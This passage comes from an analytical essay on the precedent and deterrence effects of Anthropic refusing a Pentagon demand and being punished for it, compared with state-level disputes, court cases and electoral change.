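Other companies could have learned much the same lesson whether Anthropic yielded or not. They would have seen even the most reluctant supplier give in if it had yielded, and they saw it punished when it refused. If the punishment stands, yielding would have encouraged later demands on the industry about as much as refusing did, so the precedent effect of yielding is small. If the courts remove the punishment, the effect is larger, because only yielding would then have made the next demand easier.

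Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers and 149 former judges filed or joined briefs supporting Anthropic. Such public support makes it more embarrassing for officials to punish a refusal, but also more embarrassing for them to back down. Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for the designation.

### Force, settlements and elections

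A state can answer a threat with one of its own. Beijing changed American policy in 2025 by withholding magnets, and a lawsuit would have had much less effect. Retaliation makes refusal a better deterrent, so a state that yields when it could have retaliated gives up more protection than a company that yields. If everyone already knows that a company is weak, fewer of the later demands it faces result from its having yielded, as is also true of a dependent state.

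Because states are sovereign, no court will order Washington or Beijing to keep to the truce, which weakens their assurances and strengthens the precedent effect. A company can sue its government over a broken contract, which ought to weaken the effect, but the government can also change the rules around the contract. The Pentagon demanded new terms within months of its 2025 agreement with Anthropic, and the June memo gave the government a say over every supplier's later changes to its models.

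The research on militarised disputes found that a target's record survives a change of leader, but here voters may replace the coercer, which would shorten the contest. A company that expects a friendlier administration in two years has less reason to suffer for the sake of its reputation, and less reason to fear that a concession will bring demands for decades. Contracts and court rulings last longer than an administration, however, so a later one with quite different aims could use the powers that this one establishes. Elected officials may also want different things from the company. Nvidia's arrangement with Trump did not satisfy the members of Congress who wanted tighter controls, and the heads of two House committees have since questioned both Huang and Teter about it under oath.
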